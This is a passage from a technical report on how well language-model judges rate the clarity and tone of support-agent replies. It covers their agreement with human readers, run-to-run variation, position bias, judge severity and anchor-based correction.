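*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested whether formulas or language models come closer to readers' ratings. The ratings came from *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) and covered 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers popular on Reddit's science forum. Experts had written two summaries of each paper and GPT-3 the other four. Crowdworkers rated how easy each summary was to read, from 1 to 5, and Cachola and colleagues averaged the ratings for each summary. Most ratings were high, with 66% at 4 or 5. When the researchers reduced the scale to readable (3 or more) and unreadable, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.6.

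They compared these averages with eight formulas and five openly available models. A positive correlation means that the method and the readers tended to find the same summaries easy:

| Method | Correlation with readers' average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
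| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |

Every model matched human readers' judgments of clarity better than every formula did. Flesch-Kincaid, the measure Cachola and colleagues found most often in earlier papers on plain-language summaries, was nearly useless for this.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common. For the best model that is 0.56², or about 31%, compared with about 14% for Dale-Chall and under 3% for Flesch-Kincaid. The other 69% comes from the model's errors and noise in the readers' ratings. Using the model's scores to predict the readers' average would reduce the typical error by only about 17%, compared with guessing the overall mean every time.

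Cachola and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of summaries the model and human readers rank in the same order. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.35. Ignoring ties, this means the model and readers agreed on about two pairs in three, compared with one in two by chance. That may be good enough to compare averages over hundreds of replies, but it is a weak basis for rejecting a single reply.

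The result is also less certain than it appears in the table. With 60 summaries, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.71, and the range should be wider because the summaries cover only ten papers. The best model's lead over Flesch-Kincaid was statistically significant, but its lead over Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau was not. The choice of best model also depends on the correlation measure. By Kendall's tau, the much smaller Mistral 7B did better, at 0.44. The correlations also changed with the wording of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.59 with a simpler prompt, while Gemma 7B fell from 0.54 to 0.33 when the prompt included a list of guidelines for good science writing.

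*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the general finding. It compared 23 measures on five sets of English texts, including school science lessons and answers to "why" questions. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted in three ways, took the top three places on average. Its Kendall's tau ranged from 0.43 to 0.73, depending on the texts and the prompt. Some of the sets were easier tests because their writers had deliberately aimed at different levels, such as school grades 1 to 12.

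### What background knowledge explains

Cachola and colleagues think the models do better because they take account of the knowledge a reader needs. One summary in their data describes a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS)" and adds that this is a very serious lung disease. Readers gave it 4.05 on average and the models gave it 4 or 4.5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The long medical term makes the text score as harder, and the formulas don't measure whether the term is explained.

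Readability formulas can also rate difficult text as easy. Technical abstracts contain many abbreviations, which the formulas count as simple because they are short. Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts written for specialists as the second most readable of ten collections of summaries, behind only summaries for children. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the computer science abstracts last, with an average score of 1.31 out of 5.

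The researchers offered keywords extracted from the model's explanations of its scores as further evidence. Explanations of low scores included phrases such as "expert background knowledge". But the prompt defined a score of 1 as text that "requires expert background knowledge", so the model may have just repeated its instructions.

Belem and colleagues provide better evidence. They sorted the reasons people gave for 90 readability judgements. People mentioned vocabulary most often, but also the level of schooling at which someone would meet the topic and whether the text used examples or analogies. The researchers then tested two small models that others had trained to rate texts. One rates how much expertise a text demands, and its ratings correlated with the human labels at between 0.40 and 0.67 on all five sets. The other rates clarity, coherence and sentence structure, and its correlation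 never exceeded 0.17. The researchers suggest that nearly all the texts were coherent and grammatical, so the second model gave most of them the same rating.

Modern agents' replies are almost always coherent and grammatical, so a judge asked whether a reply is "clear and well written" may give every version of an agent top marks. Asking the judge which terms or facts the customer would already have to know is more likely to reveal differences between versions.

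Models may also rate fluent writing as clearer than it is. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied Cachola and colleagues' three prompts to every abstract from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 1987 and 2024. Readability scores from six models stayed roughly flat for decades, then rose sharply after 2022, when AI writing assistants became available. Traditional readability formulas showed a decline. The paper suggests that the models respond to the fluency of AI-assisted prose and give too little weight to difficult words and sentences. That is plausible, but without readers' ratings of the same abstracts, the comparison can't show whether the models or the formulas are wrong.

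A rubric can also steer a judge towards the wrong feature. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models graded 320 news summaries, and the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the models' scores agreed with the median expert's. Agreement was moderate on coherence (0.50 and 0.59) but worse than chance on fluency (−0.42 and −0.11). The fluency rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary was entirely in lower case, so the judges may have penalised the lack of capitals while the experts ignored it. Crowdworkers did about as badly on fluency (−0.39), so the rubric is probably not the whole explanation.

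### Agreement on clarity beside agreement on tone

The studies so far correlate a judge's scores with an average or a label. *From Feelings to Metrics* instead reports how often individual people and models agree on the clarity and tone of the same replies. The paper is about "vibe-testing", in which people informally try out models on their own tasks. As a check on the paper's model judges, six graduate students compared pairs of replies from coding assistants on behalf of a described user, either a novice or an advanced developer. For each quality, they chose one reply or a tie. Three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, had already done the same task.

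These are the results for ordinary benchmark prompts. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across pairs of raters:

| Raters compared | Clarity: agreement | Clarity: kappa | Tone: agreement | Tone: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 49% ± 40 | 0.20 | 98% ± 9 | 0.94 |
| A person and a model | 57% ± 23 | 0.30 | 88% ± 13 | 0.75 |
| Two models | 70% ± 7 | 0.43 | 91% ± 5 | 0.78 |

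People agreed with one another almost perfectly about tone but poorly about clarity. On tone, the models agreed with people slightly less well than people agreed with one another, and on clarity about as well. The models agreed with each other about clarity more than they agreed with people, as Rao and Callison-Burch's judges did.

Much of the disagreement about clarity was over whether the two responses differed at all. When the researchers removed every comparison that either rater had called a tie, agreement rose to 75% between two people and 70% between a person and a model. Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement on the remaining comparisons.

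The study had only 24 comparisons with ordinary prompts, and the 15 possible pairs of students shared 35 judgements, or just over two per pair. One changed answer can move a pair's agreement from 100% to 50%, which is why the spread is so wide. The gap between 49% and 57% is therefore not meaningful. The gap between clarity and tone is much larger and probably real for these replies, but it may not hold for customer service. "Tone" here meant whether the style suited the user, which is fairly obvious when the user is a novice and one reply reads like a tutorial. The researchers also left out comparisons where their judges disagreed about the overall winner, which made the task easier.

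In eight further comparisons, the prompts included the user's own preferences and the replies were longer. Agreement on clarity fell to 20% between people and 26% between a person and a model, while two models still agreed 83% of the time. The students said they had skimmed some of the long replies. With so few comparisons and such tired readers, these figures neither show that the model judges were wrong nor support trusting them.

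### Does a clarity score predict what readers understand?

A judge that matched readers' impressions perfectly could still be a poor guide to comprehension, because those impressions are unreliable. In Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, 150 crowdworkers without medical training read summaries of biomedical papers, rated them and answered multiple-choice questions. Each paper had one summary written by a person and six written by a language model. Readers rated the two kinds about equally for simplicity and coherence, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones.

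The formulas scored all the model-written versions as easier to read than the human-written ones, although readers understood the model-written versions less well. Model-written versions also scored as easier to read in the cancer study by Stenzl and colleagues.

In the same study, individual simplicity ratings did have a weak but statistically significant relationship with comprehension. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a comprehension score about 0.04 higher on the paper's normalised scale.

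Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, found no relationship between readers' ratings and their comprehension. Each of the 50 participants read three expert-written health summaries and three that a model had personalised after a chat about the topic, then answered comprehension questions and rated the summaries on nine qualities. No correlation was larger than 0.08 in either direction. With 50 people, this rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Many participants also got perfect comprehension scores on the personalised summaries, which left little variation for ratings to predict. Guo and colleagues had 459 sets of answers in their main analysis and allowed for differences between participants, so their study was more likely to detect a weak effect.

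Neither study tested a judge's clarity score. Chan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge only to grade factual accuracy and bias. Guo and colleagues tested ten automated measures, two of which use a language model to calculate how well the sentences of a summary fit together. These coherence scores predicted comprehension almost as well as readers' own coherence ratings did (0.03 against 0.04 on the same scale), but narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The only measure that remained significant after this correction, QAEval, uses a model to answer questions from the summary.

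Gruteke Klein and colleagues come closest to testing prompted models against readers' behaviour. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults who read news paragraphs in either an original or a simplified version. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, estimated the school grade of each version. Bigger drops in estimated grade correlated only weakly, and often not significantly, with bigger gains in reading ease, such as less time spent on each word. Simple measures such as word length, word frequency and how predictable each word is in context generally did as well or better.

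This test was demanding because a model could correctly identify the easier version of every paragraph and still fail to predict how much easier it was. Reading ease also differs from comprehension. The researchers cite several studies in which simpler text made reading noticeably easier for native speakers but barely changed their test results.

None of these studies compares a prompted judge's clarity scores with readers' answers to comprehension questions, and we know of no other study that does. A developer should therefore treat a clarity score as an estimate of how clear people would say a reply is. To find out whether customers understood a refund message, a company has to ask some of them how much they will get back and when, or count how many come back with the same question.

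QAEval's result suggests a useful addition to the judge. As well as asking whether a reply is clear, the developer can have a model answer the customer's likely questions using only the reply, then compare the answers with the refund record. A wrong or missing answer points to a specific fault, but a correct one is weaker evidence of clarity, because a language model can interpret terms like "pre-authorisation hold" that many customers don't understand.

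### Naming the reader in the prompt

How clear a text is depends on what its reader already knows. A message that mentions a pre-authorisation hold may be clear to an accountant but not to other readers. Knowledge varies a great deal even within the general public. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, 83% of participants were familiar with depression as a health topic and 6% with nephritis, a kidney disease. If a judge's prompt doesn't describe the reader, its scores will depend on an assumed reader, and the developer won't know what that reader is assumed to know.

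A judge's verdict can reverse when the intended reader changes. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B on the same programming problems for several kinds of user. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons when the prompt described a beginner and 91% when it described an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things like a tutor. The verdicts don't isolate clarity from other qualities, but the preference for more or less explanation clearly contributed to the reversal.

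The refund template earlier in this report includes the question of whether "the customer" would know what the agent decided. A better version would describe that customer: "The reader is a first-time customer who does not know our returns policy or any payment terms, and whose first language may not be English." A company with very different groups of customers, such as shoppers and wholesale buyers, should grade clarity separately for each.

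Naming the reader in the prompt specifies whose understanding the judge should estimate, but doesn't ensure that it estimates well. People find this hard too, as the students in the vibe-testing study did when judging on behalf of users whose technical preferences they didn't share or fully understand. The human labels used to check a clarity judge should therefore come from people who resemble the reader in the prompt. The company's support staff, for example, know the returns policy by heart, so they are likely to miss what would confuse a new customer.

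## Asking the same judge again: how much verdicts vary between runs

A developer who sends the same refund message to the same judge twice may get a pass and then a fail, though comparisons between judges and people usually treat the judge's score as fixed. Part of this variation is deliberate, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and the rest comes from the way servers do arithmetic.

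### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. For a token with score z, the formula is:

probability = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

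T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose a judge has finished its reasoning, PASS has a score of 2, FAIL has a score of 1, and no other token is plausible. At a temperature of 1, the judge passes the reply 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token, which here would always be PASS.

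Runs can also diverge before the verdict. The refund template asks for reasoning first, and the model calculates each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. In one run the reasoning might begin with the amount and date that the agent gave, and in another with the missing payment method. The scores for PASS and FAIL on the last line will then differ between the runs.

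### Why temperature 0 leaves some variation

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the scores themselves can still change slightly. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by an AI company, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of such a large number. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

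The order of additions changes because providers save time by processing many customers' requests in one batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A developer who repeats a request an hour later will probably share the server with a different number of customers. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper about making model output reproducible, describes how the small differences then spread through the model's layers. They affect which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can alter all the text after it.

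Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers used calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

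A judge can word its reasoning differently each time and still reach the same conclusion, so eighty different texts may contain few different verdicts. But setting the temperature to 0 may not guarantee a repeatable grade, though *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) says this assumption is common in work with model judges. Developers also can't control the temperature of every model. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

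### Fifty runs of the same comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan measured how often verdicts change in practice. He used 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics, each with one reply from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could choose either reply or a tie. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

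flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

On one writing question, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply in 39 of 50 runs, so its flip rate was 1 − 39/50, or 22%.

The flip rate averaged 13.6% across both judges but varied greatly between questions. In the paper's question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions (28%). The highest was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question where its most common verdict was a tie, in 22 of 50 runs. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would give a flip rate of about 67%, although the paper describes the 56% rate as worse than a coin flip.

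The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. On the writing question, 78% of runs give the most common verdict and 22% don't, so two runs disagree 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 34%, of the time. The same calculation for every question suggests that two runs of either judge would disagree on at least 18% of the questions.

These pairs were hard to judge because Yagubyan chose replies of similar quality. The judges gave them average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when grading them separately. Flip rates should be lower when one reply is clearly better, but a developer comparing this week's agent with last week's will often have pairs as close as these.

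### Chance and position bias

Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two replies in each run. This keeps either reply from always benefiting from its position, but the flip rate then combines the effects of chance and position bias. For example, a judge that always picks the first reply isn't choosing at random, but its flip rate would be about 50% with a random order, compared with 0% with a fixed order.

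A test at temperature 0, with ten runs per question, helps separate the effect of sampling from that of position preference. GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. A lower temperature wouldn't remove a firm preference for the first position, so sampling probably caused most of GPT-4o-mini's flips. GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips are harder to explain. The paper attributes them to batching and rounding, but one question still had a flip rate of 50%, which a firm preference for one position would also produce if the order was random again.

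The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini was biased towards the first reply, because "A" won most runs on 21 of 29 questions. This evidence is weak, because the paper uses "A" both for the reply shown first and for the reply that GPT-4o-mini wrote. On ten questions, A won all 50 runs. If A means the first position, the judge ignored the content of both replies on all ten, which is hard to believe. More likely, A means GPT-4o-mini's reply, and the judge either favoured its own writing or rated those replies higher on quality.

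The swapping test by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence that position can matter, although their judges are now obsolete. A developer can measure both chance variation and position bias by running each order the same number of times and recording the results for each order separately. Changes within one order come from chance, and a consistent difference between the two orders is position bias. The refund template avoids position bias because the judge sees only one conversation.

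### Rewording the prompt and repeating the vote

Changing the prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan gave both judges a second prompt for ten of the questions and ran each version 20 times. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The first prompt lists four things to compare, including correctness and completeness, while the second lists none and asks the judge to think step by step, though Yagubyan calls them semantically equivalent. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the most common verdict in 20 runs can vary when a judge has only a slight preference. The result is still a reason to keep the prompt fixed while comparing two versions of an agent.

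Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict deals with chance more directly. Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 runs to see how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, about 3 runs were enough for 90%, and 11 for 95%. At the price of the most expensive judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, 11 verdicts would cost less than 5 cents.

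The average of 11 is a poor guide to any single question, however. The table shows how often a vote would produce the judge's usual verdict on two of the writing questions, assuming that the runs are independent and there are only two possible verdicts:

| Flip rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 78% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| 44% | 56% | 59% | 66% | 81% |

Voting takes more runs when the judge's preference is weaker. In the study, 15 of the questions had an average flip rate of 10% or more, and for these even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%. Adding more votes for such a pair makes little sense. If 11 runs split six to five, it is more informative to record that the judge couldn't choose reliably between the replies.

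The majority verdict is also only the answer the judge gives most often. The paper calls verdicts that differ from it "incorrect", but it had no human labels for these questions. Taking more votes therefore makes the result more consistent, but not necessarily more correct.

### Which qualities judges grade consistently

A flip rate doesn't account for agreement by chance, so *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha. This measure compares the disagreement among repeated ratings of the same item with the disagreement expected among ratings drawn at random from the whole set. An alpha of 1 means repeated ratings of an item never differ, and 0 means they differ as much as random draws.

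They ran three openly available models three times each on several tasks, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6:

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a summary faithful to its article? (yes or no) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Which of two MT-Bench conversations is better? | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

None of the models reached 0.8, a common threshold for good reliability. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench pairs. Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't improve consistency on the yes-or-no task.

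On a third task, the models rated news summaries from 1 to 5 for four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy, but all three models had low reliability on fluency, meaning grammar and style. This matters for clarity because a rubric criterion such as "well written" is close to fluency.

Like kappa, however, alpha can be low when one score dominates, even if the ratings rarely change. Suppose a judge rates 100 fluent summaries twice. It gives 92 of them a 5 both times, 2 of them a 4 both times, and 6 of them a 4 one time and a 5 the other. The ratings match on 94% of the summaries. But 95% of the ratings are 5s, so two ratings drawn at random would differ only about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, or about 0.37. If the judge had used 4 and 5 equally often with the same six mismatches, alpha would be 0.88.

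Scores bunched near the top may explain part of the fluency result, since even mediocre summaries by language models tend to be grammatical. If nearly every reply from a support agent earns top marks for politeness, a developer should look at the share of identical verdicts as well as alpha. A low alpha would still mean that the judge can't reliably pick out the few weaker replies.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also checked whether taking a majority vote over repeated runs brings a judge closer to human labels, which Yagubyan didn't test. On the yes-or-no task, voting over three runs raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. The researchers conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but these drops are no larger than the usual spread between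 runs. The results more safely suggest that turning off sampling makes a judge repeatable but not more accurate, while voting makes it slightly more accurate.

### Noisy verdicts and steady averages

Individual scores can vary between runs while their average barely changes. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 texts per task ten times, from 0 to 1, on qualities such as faithfulness to a source. Even with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (the starting number for a program's random choices), a single text's score typically had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 between runs. The 95% confidence intervals for the average over all the texts were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

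This happens because random errors partly cancel out. If the errors on different texts are independent, the standard deviation of the average is the standard deviation of one score divided by the square root of the number of texts. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and 200 texts, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations on either side, so it would be about 0.014 wide, in line with what the researchers found.

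The Coin Flip study also scored each reply separately on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores for the same reply had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the two replies in a pair. Averaging 50 scores would reduce the margin to under 0.2. A reply that scores 9 may therefore be no better than one that scores 8, but chance would be unlikely to produce a one-point gap between averages over hundreds of replies.

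But a steady average can be inaccurate, especially with pass/fail verdicts. Suppose a judge would usually pass 180 of 200 replies and fail 20, and every reply has a flip rate of 10%. In a typical run, 18 of the passes become fails and 2 of the fails become passes, which leaves 164 passes, or about 82% instead of 90%. The pass rate will stay between roughly 78% and 86% in most runs, so the developer sees a stable figure that is consistently too low.

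Unlike grading more replies, voting on each reply would largely remove this error. Grading more replies is still often the better use of a fixed number of calls. With 2,000 calls, grading 2,000 replies once gives a more precise average than grading 200 replies ten times, because the result also depends less on which conversations the developer happened to sample. If the flip rate is the same for two versions of an agent, both pass rates shift in a similar way, so the better version still tends to score higher, though by a smaller margin. Repeated votes are more useful when a single verdict has consequences, such as blocking a release over one rude reply.

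Even a precise average may not distinguish similar systems. Dalerci and colleagues found that their intervals were about as wide as the usual gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so they recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. They also found that switching judge models changed scores two to four times as much as rerunning the same one.

### Consistent scores that disagree with people

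Some judges hardly vary at all. One, discussed later in this report, repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time on airline and retail conversations. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether such consistency is a sign of good judgement. Two small models that run on a developer's own computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, graded each of 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people graded the same replies.

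| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average, all replies | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with people's average, writing tasks | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

Any two of the nine people correlated at 0.94 or higher, which is unusually close agreement for ratings of this kind, so the human scores were not the problem. Averaging each judge's scores over three runs had not solved it either.

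Both judges are much weaker than the models a company would probably use today. The replies they scored came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model first released in 2019, so they are also unlike the fluent text of a modern support agent. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well a current judge would do. But the study does show that a more consistent judge can agree less with people. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on reruns more often than Qwen2.5-7B, yet its scores were further from people's and correlated with them less, so a developer who chose between the two by rerunning them would have picked the worse judge.

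## Changing the judge or its version: evidence from essay grading

In Tiwari's study, replacing LLaMA-3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge would have lowered the average score by 13 points for the same replies. A rater's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than a reference is called its severity, and researchers have measured it in human examiners for decades.

The most detailed evidence about severity in language models comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers grade 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, and 1,400 are English essays from the public ASAP collection. The project took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the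 data, although only the author's own records show the date.

Essay grading overlaps with grading clarity. ENEM reviewers score each of five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40 (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, *Essay-BR*, 2021). Three of them bear on clarity: correct written Portuguese, well-organised arguments, and the language that connects those arguments. The other two, keeping to the topic and proposing a solution, have little to do with clarity.

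But students' essays are long and contain mistakes, while an agent's replies are usually short, fluent and addressed to one customer. None of the graded competencies covers empathy or politeness. The judges also returned only scores, without reasoning first. The audit is therefore better evidence of how judges use a scale than of how well they would grade a support agent.

### Severity

Suppose two judges score the clarity of five replies from 0 to 10, and the pass mark is 6:

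| Reply | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

Judges A and B rank the replies in the same order, but A passes 80% of them and B passes 40%. A constant difference like this one does not affect correlation, so the two judges would correlate equally well with any set of human scores.

Something close to this happened with the Portuguese essays. The table shows six of the 12 judges, with ENEM's total scale running from 0 to 1,000:

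| Judge | Average compared with people's | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 points higher | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 23 points lower | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 points lower | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 points lower | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | 148 points lower | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 189 points lower | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations with human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer choosing by correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points too low on average.

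The human scores for these essays came from online correction services of unknown reliability, so the zero point is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the distance between judges. The English essays have a better reference, because two trained raters scored each one. In each of the four sets, the two raters' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread out more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' was 8 to 15 times as large.

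If severity distorts the measures developers use to choose a judge, correcting for it should change which judges rank highest. This preregistered prediction failed. Some judges swapped places after the correction, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller effects, but it suggests that a developer can choose a judge by its agreement with people and deal with its severity afterwards.

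Other essay graders have also been harsh. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three collections of essays. In every collection, every model gave lower scores on average than people did, and the gap was especially large for traits such as grammar. Adding the full rubric to the prompt made all five models less harsh when they gave one overall score, but harsher on a collection that required three separate scores. Because severity depends on the prompt as well as the model, a developer can't look it up for the model alone.

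Judges aren't always this severe. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of short sentences. Their average ratings typically differed from people's by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 2% of the scale, compared with about 9% for the 12 judges of the Portuguese essays. Rating sentiment is arguably closer to judging the tone of a support message than grading an exam essay is, so the essay results may overstate the problem for tone. But the judges of o3-pro's replies and of Tiwari's texts were too generous, so a developer can't assume which way a judge will err.

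### Why repeated calls don't correct severity

Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation but not the judge's severity. If a judge scores essays 189 points too low on average, the average of 100 runs will also be about 189 points too low.

In the audit, scores for a given Portuguese essay had a standard deviation of about 98 points across judges and runs. Repeating every judge's call indefinitely would reduce this only to about 88, because most of the variation arises because some judges grade more severely than others and because judges disagree about particular essays. Sunkavalli's prediction that judges would be about as accurate as a second trained rater also failed. Even with three runs averaged, the best judge reached that standard on only one of the four English sets.

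Repeating a pairwise comparison also does little to improve accuracy when the judge keeps making the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small Qwen model judged a set of deliberately tricky comparisons correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Averaging the scores of different models is more promising, because one model's high scores can offset another's low ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models reduced the average deviation from human scores by 35% to 37%. But this works only if the models err in different directions. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays too low, so the panel's average would still have been 88 points too low.

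### Correcting severity with anchors

The direct remedy is to measure a judge's severity and correct for it. The developer has the judge score some replies that people have already scored, called anchors. If people average 74 on the anchors and the judge averages 62, the developer adds 12 to the judge's later scores.

After the preregistered analysis, Sunkavalli tested the correction on essays that had not been used to set it. Without a correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 anchors, although most of the improvement came from the first 10. A slightly more flexible correction, which also stretches or shrinks the judge's scale, reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors.

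The remaining error is large because the correction doesn't change how a judge ranks one essay relative to another. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally failed 56% of all essays when people had passed them. Correcting its scores with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the share of all essays that it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong. Correcting a pass rate takes a different method, which a later section explains.

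A single correction also works only if a judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. On two of the four English sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. One set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse.

Anchors should come from the developer's own conversations and be graded with the same rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh changed considerably, but rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed it. The number of anchors needed depends on the trait being graded. Kucia and colleagues could often detect harsh grading of grammar with a very small sample of essays, but typically needed many more for content and organisation.

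### When a new version looks like a worse agent

A correction lasts only as long as the judge stays the same. The audit includes five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and average scores on the Portuguese essays shifted in all five by more than chance would explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
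| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Suppose a company tracks the tone of its support agent on a scale from 0 to 100. Its first judge is as harsh as Sonnet 4.5 was on the essays, about 6 points too low, and in June the company switches to one as harsh as Sonnet 4.6, about 19 points too low. In July it improves the agent:

| Month | Score people would give | Score on the dashboard |
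|---|---|---|
| May | 80 | 74 |
| June | 80 | 61 |
| July | 85 | 66 |

The dashboard shows a sharp drop in scores in June, and July still looks worse than May even though the agent has improved since then. The company might therefore undo a good change. A switch to a more lenient judge could instead hide a real decline. The audit didn't measure tone, so the shift in tone scores could be smaller or larger than in this example.

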